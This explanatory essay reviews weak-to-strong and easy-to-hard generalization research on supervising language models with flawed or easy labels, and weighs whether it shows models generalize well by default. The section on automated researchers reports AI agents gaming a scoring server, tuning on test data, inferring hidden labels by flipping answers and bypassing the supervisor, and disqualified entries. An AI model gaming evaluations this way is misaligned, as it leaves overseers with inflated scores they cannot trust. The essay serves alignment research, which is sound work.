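# Do weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard results show that AI models generalize well by default?

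## What is the claim, and what would be evidence for it?

Generalization is how a trained model behaves on cases its training did not cover. Developers usually train language models on examples that differ slightly from what they want, because the people or models that produce the examples make mistakes and cannot check everything. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at OpenAI, and others at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of North Carolina, reported that this often matters less than one might fear. Models trained on a weaker model's flawed answers often became more accurate than the weaker model, and models trained only on easy problems often did well on hard ones. One interpretation is that language models already tend to do what their trainers meant, so much of the work of supervising very capable AI systems may be unnecessary. Whether the experiments support this interpretation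 depends on what they measured and what else could explain the results.

### How people train language models, and where their checking runs out

Developers first pretrain a large language model, training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about code, chess, chemistry and how people argue, but it does not readily follow instructions. Finetuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a chosen set of examples. Each example has a label, the answer that training pushes the model toward, such as "true" or "false" for a claim or the best move for a chess position.

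For chat assistants, the labels are largely human preferences. People compare several responses to the same request. Developers then train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works well as long as the people comparing responses can tell good ones from bad ones.

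*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the limits of human supervision. If an assistant wrote a million lines of complicated code, human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant's answers about it are honest. They could still supply labels, but some of the labels would be wrong, and nobody would know which.

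Suppose the reviewers mark each program as safe or unsafe but regularly miss one subtle kind of security hole. A model could learn at least two rules that fit most of the reviewers' labels. The intended behavior, meaning what the trainers wanted the model to learn, is to judge whether a program is safe, which conflicts with the labels wherever the reviewers erred. The model could instead learn to predict whether these reviewers would call the program safe. This is imitation of the supervisor, errors included, and training on the labels rewards it because it matches all of them. EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, raised the worry that a student could in principle reach a lower loss (the error score that training drives down) by modelling the supervisor's inaccuracies along with the task.

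One broad response is to improve the labels through scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. For instance, one model can criticize another's output, or people can split a problem into pieces small enough to check. The other response is to accept poor labels and rely on the model to perform better than its labels. How far that can go without help depends on default generalization, which is how a model behaves on cases its training did not cover when nobody did anything special to steer that behavior.

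### Two experiments that stand in for the real case

If nobody can grade superhuman work, nobody can grade the results of training on it, so the claim can't be tested directly. Both experimental designs instead use easier tasks with known answers, which the experimenters withhold from the model and use for scoring.

Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They finetuned it on correct labels, which made it a weak supervisor that was competent but often wrong. They then finetuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's answers to new questions, including its mistakes. This is called naive finetuning when no method is added to resist the errors. They also separately finetuned the same large pretrained model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough estimate of the best the large model can do on that task. The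 tasks were 22 language-classification datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the human comparison data OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

To score a student, they used the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

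Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the student trained on the weak labels gets 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

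In this example, a model with a PGR of 0.5 still gets one answer in four wrong. The formula also leaves out how accurate the large model was before it was trained on the weak labels. Suppose its zero-shot accuracy, meaning its accuracy from a prompt alone without examples or further training, was already 80%. Training on the weak labels would then have lowered its accuracy by five points, but the PGR would still be 0.5.

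The second design uses no faulty labels. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) observed that people label easy problems well and hard ones badly, so they trained models on correctly labeled easy problems and tested them on hard ones. They defined hardness in seven ways. Six are human notions: school grade, expert difficulty rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, and number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly a language model does on the problem. In one dataset, the easy set is high-school science and mathematics and the hard set is the college version. In another, of arithmetic word problems, easy problems take two or three steps and hard ones take six to eleven.

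Their measure is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR. All three scores in it are scores on the hard test items:

SGR = (trained on easy data − untrained) / (trained on hard data − untrained)

A score of 100% means that easy training data are as useful as hard data, and 0% means that training on easy problems gained nothing over asking the untrained model. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as the baseline because it could do far better than a trained weak model in their experiments, so a comparison with the weak model would overstate what the strong model gained from training. They use "training" loosely, to cover adjusting the model's weights, fitting a small classifier on top of a frozen model, and placing eight or ten solved examples in the prompt.

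The weak-label experiment represents a human supervisor who grades everything and gets some of it wrong without noticing, while the easy-data experiment represents one who grades only what they are sure of. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, described a hope that relies on the second kind of supervision in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He hoped that a model trained to tell the truth on questions people can answer would carry the concept of truth over to questions they cannot. A good SGR in the easy-data experiment is evidence about how far a correctly taught skill extends past the examples. It is not evidence that a model will resist bad supervision, because correct labels contain no mistakes to copy. Burns and colleagues, who also ran some easy-to-hard tests, thought it unclear which setup is closer to the problem people will eventually face.

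### The benign reading, premise by premise

The benign reading is the view that these results show pretrained models already lean toward the intended behavior. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Pretraining has already given the model the intended concept, such as safe code or a true statement.
2. Finetuning selects among functions (rules that take an input to an output) that the model can easily reach. It does not build a new one out of the labels.
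3. The function it selects is the intended one and not a copy of the labeler.
4. What holds for the tested tasks holds for values too, and for work beyond human ability.

The first two both treat finetuning as elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has rather than teaching it something new. On this view, a few thousand imperfect labels can be enough, because they only have to indicate a concept or task the model has already learned. Which concept or task they elicit depends on its salience, meaning how readily the model's existing representations yield it.

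The third premise does not follow from the first two, though people sometimes write as if it did. A model that has read a large share of what humans have written may well already have a concept of safe code, but it may equally have a concept of what a tired reviewer would say about the code. The labels fit the second concept slightly better, so anyone who defends the benign reading has to explain what else would lead the model to use the first.

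Burns and colleagues do not endorse the strong version of the claim. They assert the first two premises, which are their reason for expecting the experiment to work. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. They treat the third premise as a hope. They point out that naive finetuning directly trains the student to imitate its supervisor, and they looked for signs of such imitation. They do not claim the fourth premise. Parts of it appear in a list of assumptions that their plan for aligning superhuman systems would need, but they do not regard these assumptions as valid by default. They found their results highly encouraging, since students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, but they also concluded that naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman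 models without further work. Collin Burns, previewing the paper in the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, said of AI systems smarter than humans that "we currently do not know how to align these models".

Hase and colleagues hold a narrower version of the first two premises. They found that training on easy data gave most of the benefit of training on hard data, and they hypothesize that easy examples elicit latent knowledge and skill regardless of how hard the test problem is. They limit the conclusion to the tasks they studied. The wider field also treated the question as open. The entry on this research in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, describes between 2 and 20 people working full time to find techniques that do better than RLHF and the point at which those techniques fail.

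The case for the fourth premise comes from essays. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, that further training quickly moves them toward the good, and that each aligned model can then help supervise its slightly smarter successor. Its author admits to not being fully convinced, but concludes that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* similarly argues that the processes that make large models competent also give them strong tendencies toward normal human standards of behavior, so alignment comes with capability.

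The first essay's evidence is how chat models behave: they are hard to make dishonest by prompting alone, they rarely exploit flaws in their reward, and their written reasoning looks candid. It does not use weak-to-strong experiments. The four-premise argument is therefore a composite, with the first half from the experimenters and most of the rest from the essayists. In the experiments, "default" means naive finetuning with nothing added, but in the essay it includes the usual safety work, since its author still wants developers to "do all the obvious things for alignment". So someone could accept the essay's conclusion and still expect a model naively finetuned on bad labels to go wrong.

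### Three other ways to get the same numbers

The familiarity reading is that the student did well because its pretraining data already contained the task, or examples of human-level performance on it. This possibility is known as pretraining leakage. The labels would then only have drawn out what the student had learned in pretraining, which would not include examples of superhuman work.

On the failed-copying reading, the student beat its supervisor because it happened to be bad at copying a small model's odd mistakes. On this reading, a more capable student would copy its supervisor's mistakes well, and so would a student with human supervisors, whose mistakes appear throughout its pretraining data.

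The third reading is that accuracy is weak evidence about a system's goals. A high score shows that the system can produce correct answers when tested, but not what it will try to achieve when it acts.

Burns and colleagues raised the first two themselves, as ways their setup might be too optimistic. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* raises the broader doubt that there are "important disanalogies" between such experiments and the real goal of alignment. These readings conflict with different parts of the benign one. On the familiarity reading, the first three premises can hold for the tested tasks but don't carry over to superhuman work. The failed-copying reading challenges the third premise. On the reading about goals, every number in both papers can be correct and the step to values still fails.

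### When a result counts as evidence

All of these readings are compatible with a student that beats its teacher. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much such a result is worth. For two readings A and B and a result E, its odds form is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The left side is the odds of A against B after the result. The first factor on the right is the odds before the result. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the result under A divided by its probability under B, and it is the only part that comes from the experiment.

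If the probability that the strong student is more accurate than its weak supervisor is 0.9 on the benign reading and 0.8 on the failed-copying reading, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Seeing that result would move someone who started at even odds to about 53% for the benign reading. The figures are invented, but any two similar probabilities would also shift the odds only slightly. Ten independent results of this kind would multiply to a factor of about 3.2. The 22 datasets give less evidence than 22 independent results would, because they were all run through one design with one family of models. If pretraining made one of those tasks familiar, it probably made many of them familiar.

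Before the first experiments, one could have expected a student trained on flawed labels to just reproduce the flaws. Burns and colleagues wrote of the student's gains over its supervisor that "it is not obvious why this should happen at all". If a gain had a probability of 0.1 under pure imitation and 0.9 under the benign reading, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and observing a gain would move the benign reading from even odds to 90%. A gain is therefore strong evidence against pure imitation, but only weak evidence for choosing among the readings under which it was already likely.

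Telling these readings apart takes experiments where they predict different results. Testing the familiarity reading requires a task that the model could not have seen in pretraining, even indirectly. If that reading is right, most of the gain should disappear on such a task, whereas under the benign reading it should remain. An easier check is to look up the strong model's zero-shot performance. If it already matches the student's score, the gain over the supervisor reflects what the strong model could do beforehand, and the weak labels contributed little.

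To test whether the student merely failed to copy the supervisor's mistakes, the experimenter can make those mistakes easy to predict without changing how many there are. A student that leans toward the intended concept should still avoid them, while one that was only bad at copying should now reproduce them. If the gain had a 0.8 probability of surviving this change under the benign reading and 0.2 under the other, a single clean result would shift the odds by a factor of 4, more than the ten repetitions above. The size of the gain can also help distinguish the readings. A confident version of the benign reading implies a PGR near 1, so a small positive PGR is evidence against it.

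Goals are harder to test. A system that had a different goal, but did well in training by answering correctly, would score just as high on a test of correct answers as a system with the intended goal. The likelihood ratio between the two stays near 1 however high the score, so more tests of the same kind do not help. Evidence about goals has to come from situations in which the intended goal and the alternatives lead to different behavior.

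## How far do strong models surpass weak supervisors?

If pretrained models lean strongly toward the intended behavior, students should come close to their strong ceilings, which is much harder than beating their weak supervisors. In the first experiments, published in December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing of models. The students closed between almost none and more than half of the gap between their supervisors and their strong ceilings, depending on the task and the two models. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models, tried it on unfamiliar data, and used AI agents to search for training methods that close the rest of the gap.

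### Naive finetuning on language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues turned their 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions, balanced so that guessing scores about 50%. The datasets cover topics such as school science, the sentiment of tweets, and whether an excuse is reasonable. The supervisor trained on half of each dataset and labeled the other half for the student. Its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is yes, so they included the supervisor's uncertainty.

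On these datasets, naive finetuning recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when a very small supervisor trained a student with many orders of magnitude more compute. The share recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is the most favorable result for the view that models generalize well by default, because human supervisors will stay roughly as capable as they are now while models improve.

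On chess the trend was the opposite, and for any given supervisor the PGR fell as the student grew. The student read a game's moves up to a puzzle position and had to produce the best next move. The weak labels were the supervisor's top choices. The PGR could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors.

The third task, reward modeling, was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people had preferred. It is the only one of the three tasks that is itself a step in training chat assistants. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in compute. Burns and colleagues left open why students did so much worse on reward modeling than on the language tasks.

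These gains are strong evidence that the students don't just imitate their supervisors, but they give much less support to the confident claim that models generalize well by default. On the language tasks, the largest students close about half the gap between their supervisor's performance and what they could achieve with correct labels. Students do badly on chess when the supervisor is very weak, and on predicting preferences.

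### The confidence loss

Naive finetuning penalizes the student for disagreeing with a label even when the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to offset that penalty by also rewarding the student for standing by its own answers. Their confidence loss is:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student puts less probability on the answer the target favors. The first term trains the student to match the supervisor's label, as in naive finetuning. In the second term, the target is the student's own current answer, f̂_t(x), which is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the second term counts.

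The two terms combine into a single target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the student gives it 80%, and the threshold is 50%. Under naive finetuning the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student toward the supervisor's "no". With the combined target, the student's 80% counts as 1 because it is above the threshold. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training keeps the student's answer at "yes" and slightly raises its probability.

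Burns and colleagues started α at 0 because a student that has not yet learned the task would only reinforce its own guesses. They raised α over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also adjusted the threshold so that exactly half the questions in each batch counted as yes, which stops the student from satisfying the second term by answering yes to everything. This adjustment relies on knowing that half the correct answers are yes, which is information beyond the individual weak labels. The adjustment made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few cases.

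With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student almost reached its ceiling. The method helped mainly when the gap between the models was wide. With smaller students it did slightly worse than naive finetuning, and on some datasets it lowered accuracy.

The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure default generalization, because someone had to design the loss, choose α, and confirm that the change helped. Burns and colleagues scored their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of this testing. The comparable figure for naive finetuning is 25%. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for naive finetuning, about half the gap, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level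 of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

The jump from 25% to 80% came without any additional correct labels, so most of the ability must already have been within the student's reach, and naive finetuning had failed to bring it out. This supports the idea that finetuning can elicit what a model already knows, but counts against the idea that ordinary training on weak labels reliably selects the intended function.

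In a later paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), Xu, Yao and colleagues also concluded from a mathematical analysis that more confident predictions can help a student outperform its supervisor. In their experiments, adding reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the prediction and the label in the penalty, consistently improved students' performance.

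Most of the other simple remedies that Burns and colleagues tried did not beat naive finetuning. These included limiting how far training could change the model's weights, training on rephrased questions, and adding random noise to the labels. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. These trials were preliminary, and the researchers thought some of the methods might work with better tuning.

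### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

In bootstrapping, the weak supervisor labels data for a somewhat larger model, which labels new data for a still larger one, and so on up to the strong student. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, where naive finetuning worked across small gaps between supervisor and student but failed across large ones. They used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. PGR increased, most for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had leveled off without bootstrapping.

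In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. On both, the naive PGR had held steady or risen as the gap widened, so dividing the gap into smaller steps had less room to help. Bootstrapping therefore offers limited support for the hope that each aligned model could supervise a slightly smarter successor. It helps when a wide gap causes poor generalization, but in reward modeling even narrow gaps gave a low PGR.

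### Replications on open models

OpenAI's models and preference data are private, so outside researchers rebuilt the experiment with models that anyone can download. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters (adjustable weights), to supervise Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion. They tested this pair on 25 datasets, most of them from the OpenAI study. On four, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all the other 21.

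EleutherAI's standard training already included the confidence term, with α at 0.5, so the count of 21 is not strictly a result for naive finetuning. But the term seems to have made little difference at this scale. Training with it did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a significance test on the average difference gave p = 0.135, which is weak evidence of any typical benefit. OpenAI's results showed a similarly small effect for models of about this size.

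No other addition reliably improved on ordinary training. In one test, EleutherAI let the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. In others, they fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a question). They used the classifiers to answer the questions directly, to discard the 10% of labels that looked most suspicious, or to replace the weak labels. These methods occasionally outperformed the ordinary student but did badly on many datasets.

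EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. They also acknowledged that larger models might behave differently. A third possibility is that nobody had yet found the right method for models of this size.

Newer open models often have high PGRs, but these can be misleading. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students on a small model's answers to multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. Unlike the OpenAI team, they did not first finetune the supervisor on correct labels. In one pair of OLMo2 models, the supervisor got 43.1% right, the student naively finetuned on its answers got 74.7%, and the same student trained on correct labels got 81.2%, which gives a PGR of 83%.

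But the OLMo2 student had already scored 73.8% before any training. Weak labels added 0.9 points, which is 12% of the 7.4 points that correct labels added. A pairing of Qwen3 models had a similar PGR of 96%, but its weak labels achieved 82% of the improvement from correct labels. They raised the student from 77.3% to 83.8%, compared with 85.2% for correct labels.

*Trust Functions* nearly closed the remaining gap with the method it is named after. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of its labels was correct. They then trained the student only on the labels that the network rated most trustworthy. On these multiple-choice tasks, the result was statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels in five of eight settings, and better in one. The method still depends on good supervision, because training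 the network requires correct labels from a related dataset.

### A search by automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find better weak-to-strong methods than people had. They gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could propose ideas, write code, train models and read what the others had found. The weak supervisor was the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the strong student was Qwen3 4B. The main task was again to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

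To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The best reached a PGR of 23%. Naive finetuning was among the four, so default generalization on this task recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. In another five days, the agents found a method that reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

Several of the agents' methods use the student's internal representations to decide which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 93%, looks for a pattern in those representations that gives consistent answers when the order of the two responses changes. It then gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the weak label. Another, with a PGR of 75%, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups similar cases.

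These results weaken EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training already elicits nearly all of a small student's ability, although the tasks were different. Using models of similar size and the same kind of weak labels, the agents found methods that elicited far more. As with the confidence loss, the student could do more than its default behavior after training showed.

The 97% probably overstates how well the method would work on new data. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, so they were tuning their methods on the test set. Some retrained models from many random starting points and kept the ones that happened to score well. Some changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. On a mathematics task, one agent skipped the supervisor after noticing that the most common answer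 to each problem was usually right. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Anthropic disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues concluded that methods found this way need testing on new datasets.

They did this with two of the methods, allowing some settings to change but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the work, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 94% on checking mathematics answers and 47% on checking code. The second method reached 75% on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relies on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

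The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, within the noise. The announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account it had reached 78% in the original search. The method that reached 97% therefore remains untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had failed to get usable preferences from Sonnet 4, because they had only asked it to choose between two responses without reasoning first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents' methods for reducing ten known alignment failures did carry over to a much larger model, but that work did not test weak supervision.

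This kind of search needs a score based on correct answers, which nobody would have for superhuman work. Developers could still use it to find a method on tasks they can check, then apply that method to tasks they can't. The results on code and on Sonnet 4 are more informative about whether this would work than the 97% is.

### Supervisors and students on unfamiliar data

In the original experiments, the supervisor's training data, the data it labeled and the test data all came from the same source. People supervising advanced systems would often have to judge material unlike anything they had trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by training the supervisor on one kind of data and having it label another.

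Results on images were poor. When Jeon and colleagues trained the supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones, the student was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of 19 types of corruption. They also tested wildlife photos from cameras in new places, tissue slides from new hospitals, and satellite images from a different period. The table gives their PGRs for naive finetuning, except the image figure for familiar data, which is calculated from their accuracies.

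| Task | Supervisor and student | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | AlexNet, DINO | 61% | 1.8% (average of three datasets) |
| Product reviews | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 11% |
| Product reviews | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 30% |
| Harmless responses | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 22% |

Jeon and colleagues write that naive weak-to-strong generalization fails under such shifts. That matches their image results, but on text the PGR stayed positive in every pairing they tried, including one that moved from Indian to American medical exam questions. The drop on text may be larger than it looks, because the students in the review and response tasks had more training examples on the unfamiliar data. Combining three supervisors, with weights learned during training, raised the average PGR on the three unfamiliar image datasets to 16%, which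 still left most of the gap.

A shift can also come after training, when a student is given cases unlike those its supervisor labeled. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on others of the same broad kind. In one case, a naively finetuned Qwen3 8B student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another dataset about harmlessness. The confidence loss did not solve the problem, as one student trained with it had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset but transferred negatively to another.

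A PGR that large means the gap between supervisor and ceiling was tiny. If the ceiling is 0.1 points above the supervisor, a student that scores only 1.5 points above the supervisor has a PGR of 1,500%. When supervisor and ceiling are this close, the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor is a better measure.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels pulls the student's representations away from general features learned in pretraining and toward quirks of one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained representations. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of accuracy gains and transfer, which is consistent with that explanation. Even with the penalty, a Qwen student trained on one helpfulness dataset slightly outperformed its supervisor there but was 2.61 points worse than the supervisor on a second helpfulness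 dataset.

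## Do models trained on easy problems solve hard ones?

Labeling only easy problems keeps most wrong labels out of the training data, but the model has to solve harder problems without labeled examples of them. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that easy training data usually gave at least 70% of the benefit of hard training data. Later studies measured difficulty differently or tested wider gaps between easy and hard. Several found small gains, and some found losses.

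### Easy examples and hard exam questions

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, which Meta released in 2023. For the main results, they prompted it with solved examples that were either all easy or all hard.

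The supervision gap recovered (SGR) was 96% to 100% on school science (depending on the measure of hardness), 97% on the college questions, 79% on the word problems and 72% on the trivia. Adjusting the model's weights on 160 examples gave similar results, except on the word problems, where easy training did worse. On the college questions, the SGR stayed near 100% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If that continued, easy labels would remain useful as models improve.

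The examples might only have shown the model how to format an answer. To check this, Hase and colleagues wrote trivial questions in the same format and used those as examples. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format could not fully explain the results.

They also found that, assuming hard questions cost twice as much to label, easy training data more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions for the same money. Easy data also gave higher accuracy on the college questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

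### A large share of a small gain

The SGR can be high even when training on easy data improves a model only slightly. Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly before training, 53% after training on easy data, and 54% after training on hard data. The SGR is (53 − 50) / (54 − 50), or 75%, but easy training has added only three correct answers per hundred questions, and the model still gets 47 wrong. If chance moved the easy-trained score by just one point, to 52% or 54%, the SGR would change to 50% or 100%.

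Some of the real gaps were nearly this narrow. With no examples, Llama-2-70b got 85.9% of all the school science questions right, and ten examples of mixed difficulty raised that to 91.8%. On the high-school and college questions together, the examples raised its score from 48.3% to 56.8%. But on the word problems, eight examples raised accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%. Eight examples can hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so most of that jump must be elicitation. Hase and colleagues likewise did not conclude that they were teaching the model entirely new skills.

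Narrow gaps and small test sets make most of the SGR estimates imprecise. For hard questions, the estimates with 95% confidence intervals were 97% ± 59 percentage points on the college questions and 72% ± 93 on the trivia. School science had a much tighter estimate of 96% ± 10 when school grade defined hardness. The claim that easy data recover 70% to 100% of the gap is therefore well supported for school science but much less certain for the other three sets.

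The benefit also shrank as the examples became easier. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples gave an SGR of 74%, and third-grade examples gave 57%. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorized some of the test questions during pretraining.

### OpenAI's chess puzzles

For their main easy-to-hard test, Burns and colleagues used puzzles from the chess website Lichess. The site treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle, and rates both on the Elo scale used for chess players. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, those rated no higher than a cutoff between 800 and 1300. They then tested the models on all puzzles, and separately on those rated 2000 or higher.

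Averaged over all puzzles, the finetuned models beat their zero-shot performance, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated 800 or below. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or more, well above anything in the training data, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than zero-shot, and sometimes slightly worse. The SGR for puzzles rated 2000 or higher is therefore zero or below, assuming that training on hard puzzles helps at all.

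The researchers also ran tests on some of their language tasks, using two definitions of difficulty. In one test, a question counted as harder if only larger models reliably answered it. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder questions in the training data, though large models trained on easy questions often did well. In the other test, GPT-4 judged which question in each pair was easier. Training on the questions it ranked easiest worked very well.

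The second result may be too favorable. If GPT-4's rankings were noisy, some of the "easy" training questions were hard, and the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions was smaller than it looked. For example, GPT-4 tended to rank long questions as harder, although the extra context may have made them easier for small models.

### An evaluator trained on easy mathematics

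Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so the ability to check might carry over to hard problems better than the ability to solve. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They trained an evaluator, a reward model that scores solutions, on problems from levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5, for which it had seen no labels. The solutions came from versions of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, also finetuned only on the easy levels.

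The evaluator can help choose among many attempts at a problem. In an example the researchers selected, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to travel a hallway, and the task is to find the hallway's length. The most common answer, 36 meters, got 139 votes, while the correct answer, 10 meters, got 99. Weighting each vote by the evaluator's score gave the wrong answer a total of 11.3 and the correct answer 23.7.

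The 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% across all five levels with this kind of weighted choice among 1,024 solutions, compared with 46.0% with a plain majority vote among 256. Sun and colleagues report that weighting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

The other use is to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved in a single attempt. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in one finetuning dataset, and ChatGPT wrote those in the other.

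| Finetuning data | Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 solutions | Finetuning on easy problems only | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 solutions | Plus reinforcement learning on easy problems, using known answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4 solutions | Plus reinforcement learning on all problems, using the evaluator | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| ChatGPT solutions | Finetuning on easy problems only | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
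| ChatGPT solutions | Plus reinforcement learning on easy problems, using known answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| ChatGPT solutions | Plus reinforcement learning on all problems, using the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The overall score of 34.0% beat the previous best result for reinforcement learning, 33.0%, which came from a model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. On the hard ones, the evaluator and reinforcement learning together added 2.7 points in one case and 1.1 in the other, or about seven and three more problems solved out of roughly 260.

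Sun and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with known answers at every difficulty level. Accuracy on hard problems was 10.7% and 13.4%, lower than with answers to easy problems alone. The small gains on hard problems may therefore be due more to the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model than to a failure to generalize from easy training.

The evaluator also helped with programming. After training on introductory exercises only, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of interview-level problems when it gave one answer per problem. When an evaluator trained on the same exercises picked the best of 16 answers, the share solved rose to 10.7%. On 100 competition problems, the number solved went from one to three.

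### Difficulty according to thousands of models

School grades and expert ratings describe what people find hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured what language models find hard. They collected the answers that thousands of models had given to six sets of test questions on a public leaderboard. They then fitted a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together:

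P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is two units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions by difficulty and split it into ten equal groups. They finetuned a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and subtracted its zero-shot accuracy from the result. They did this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions.

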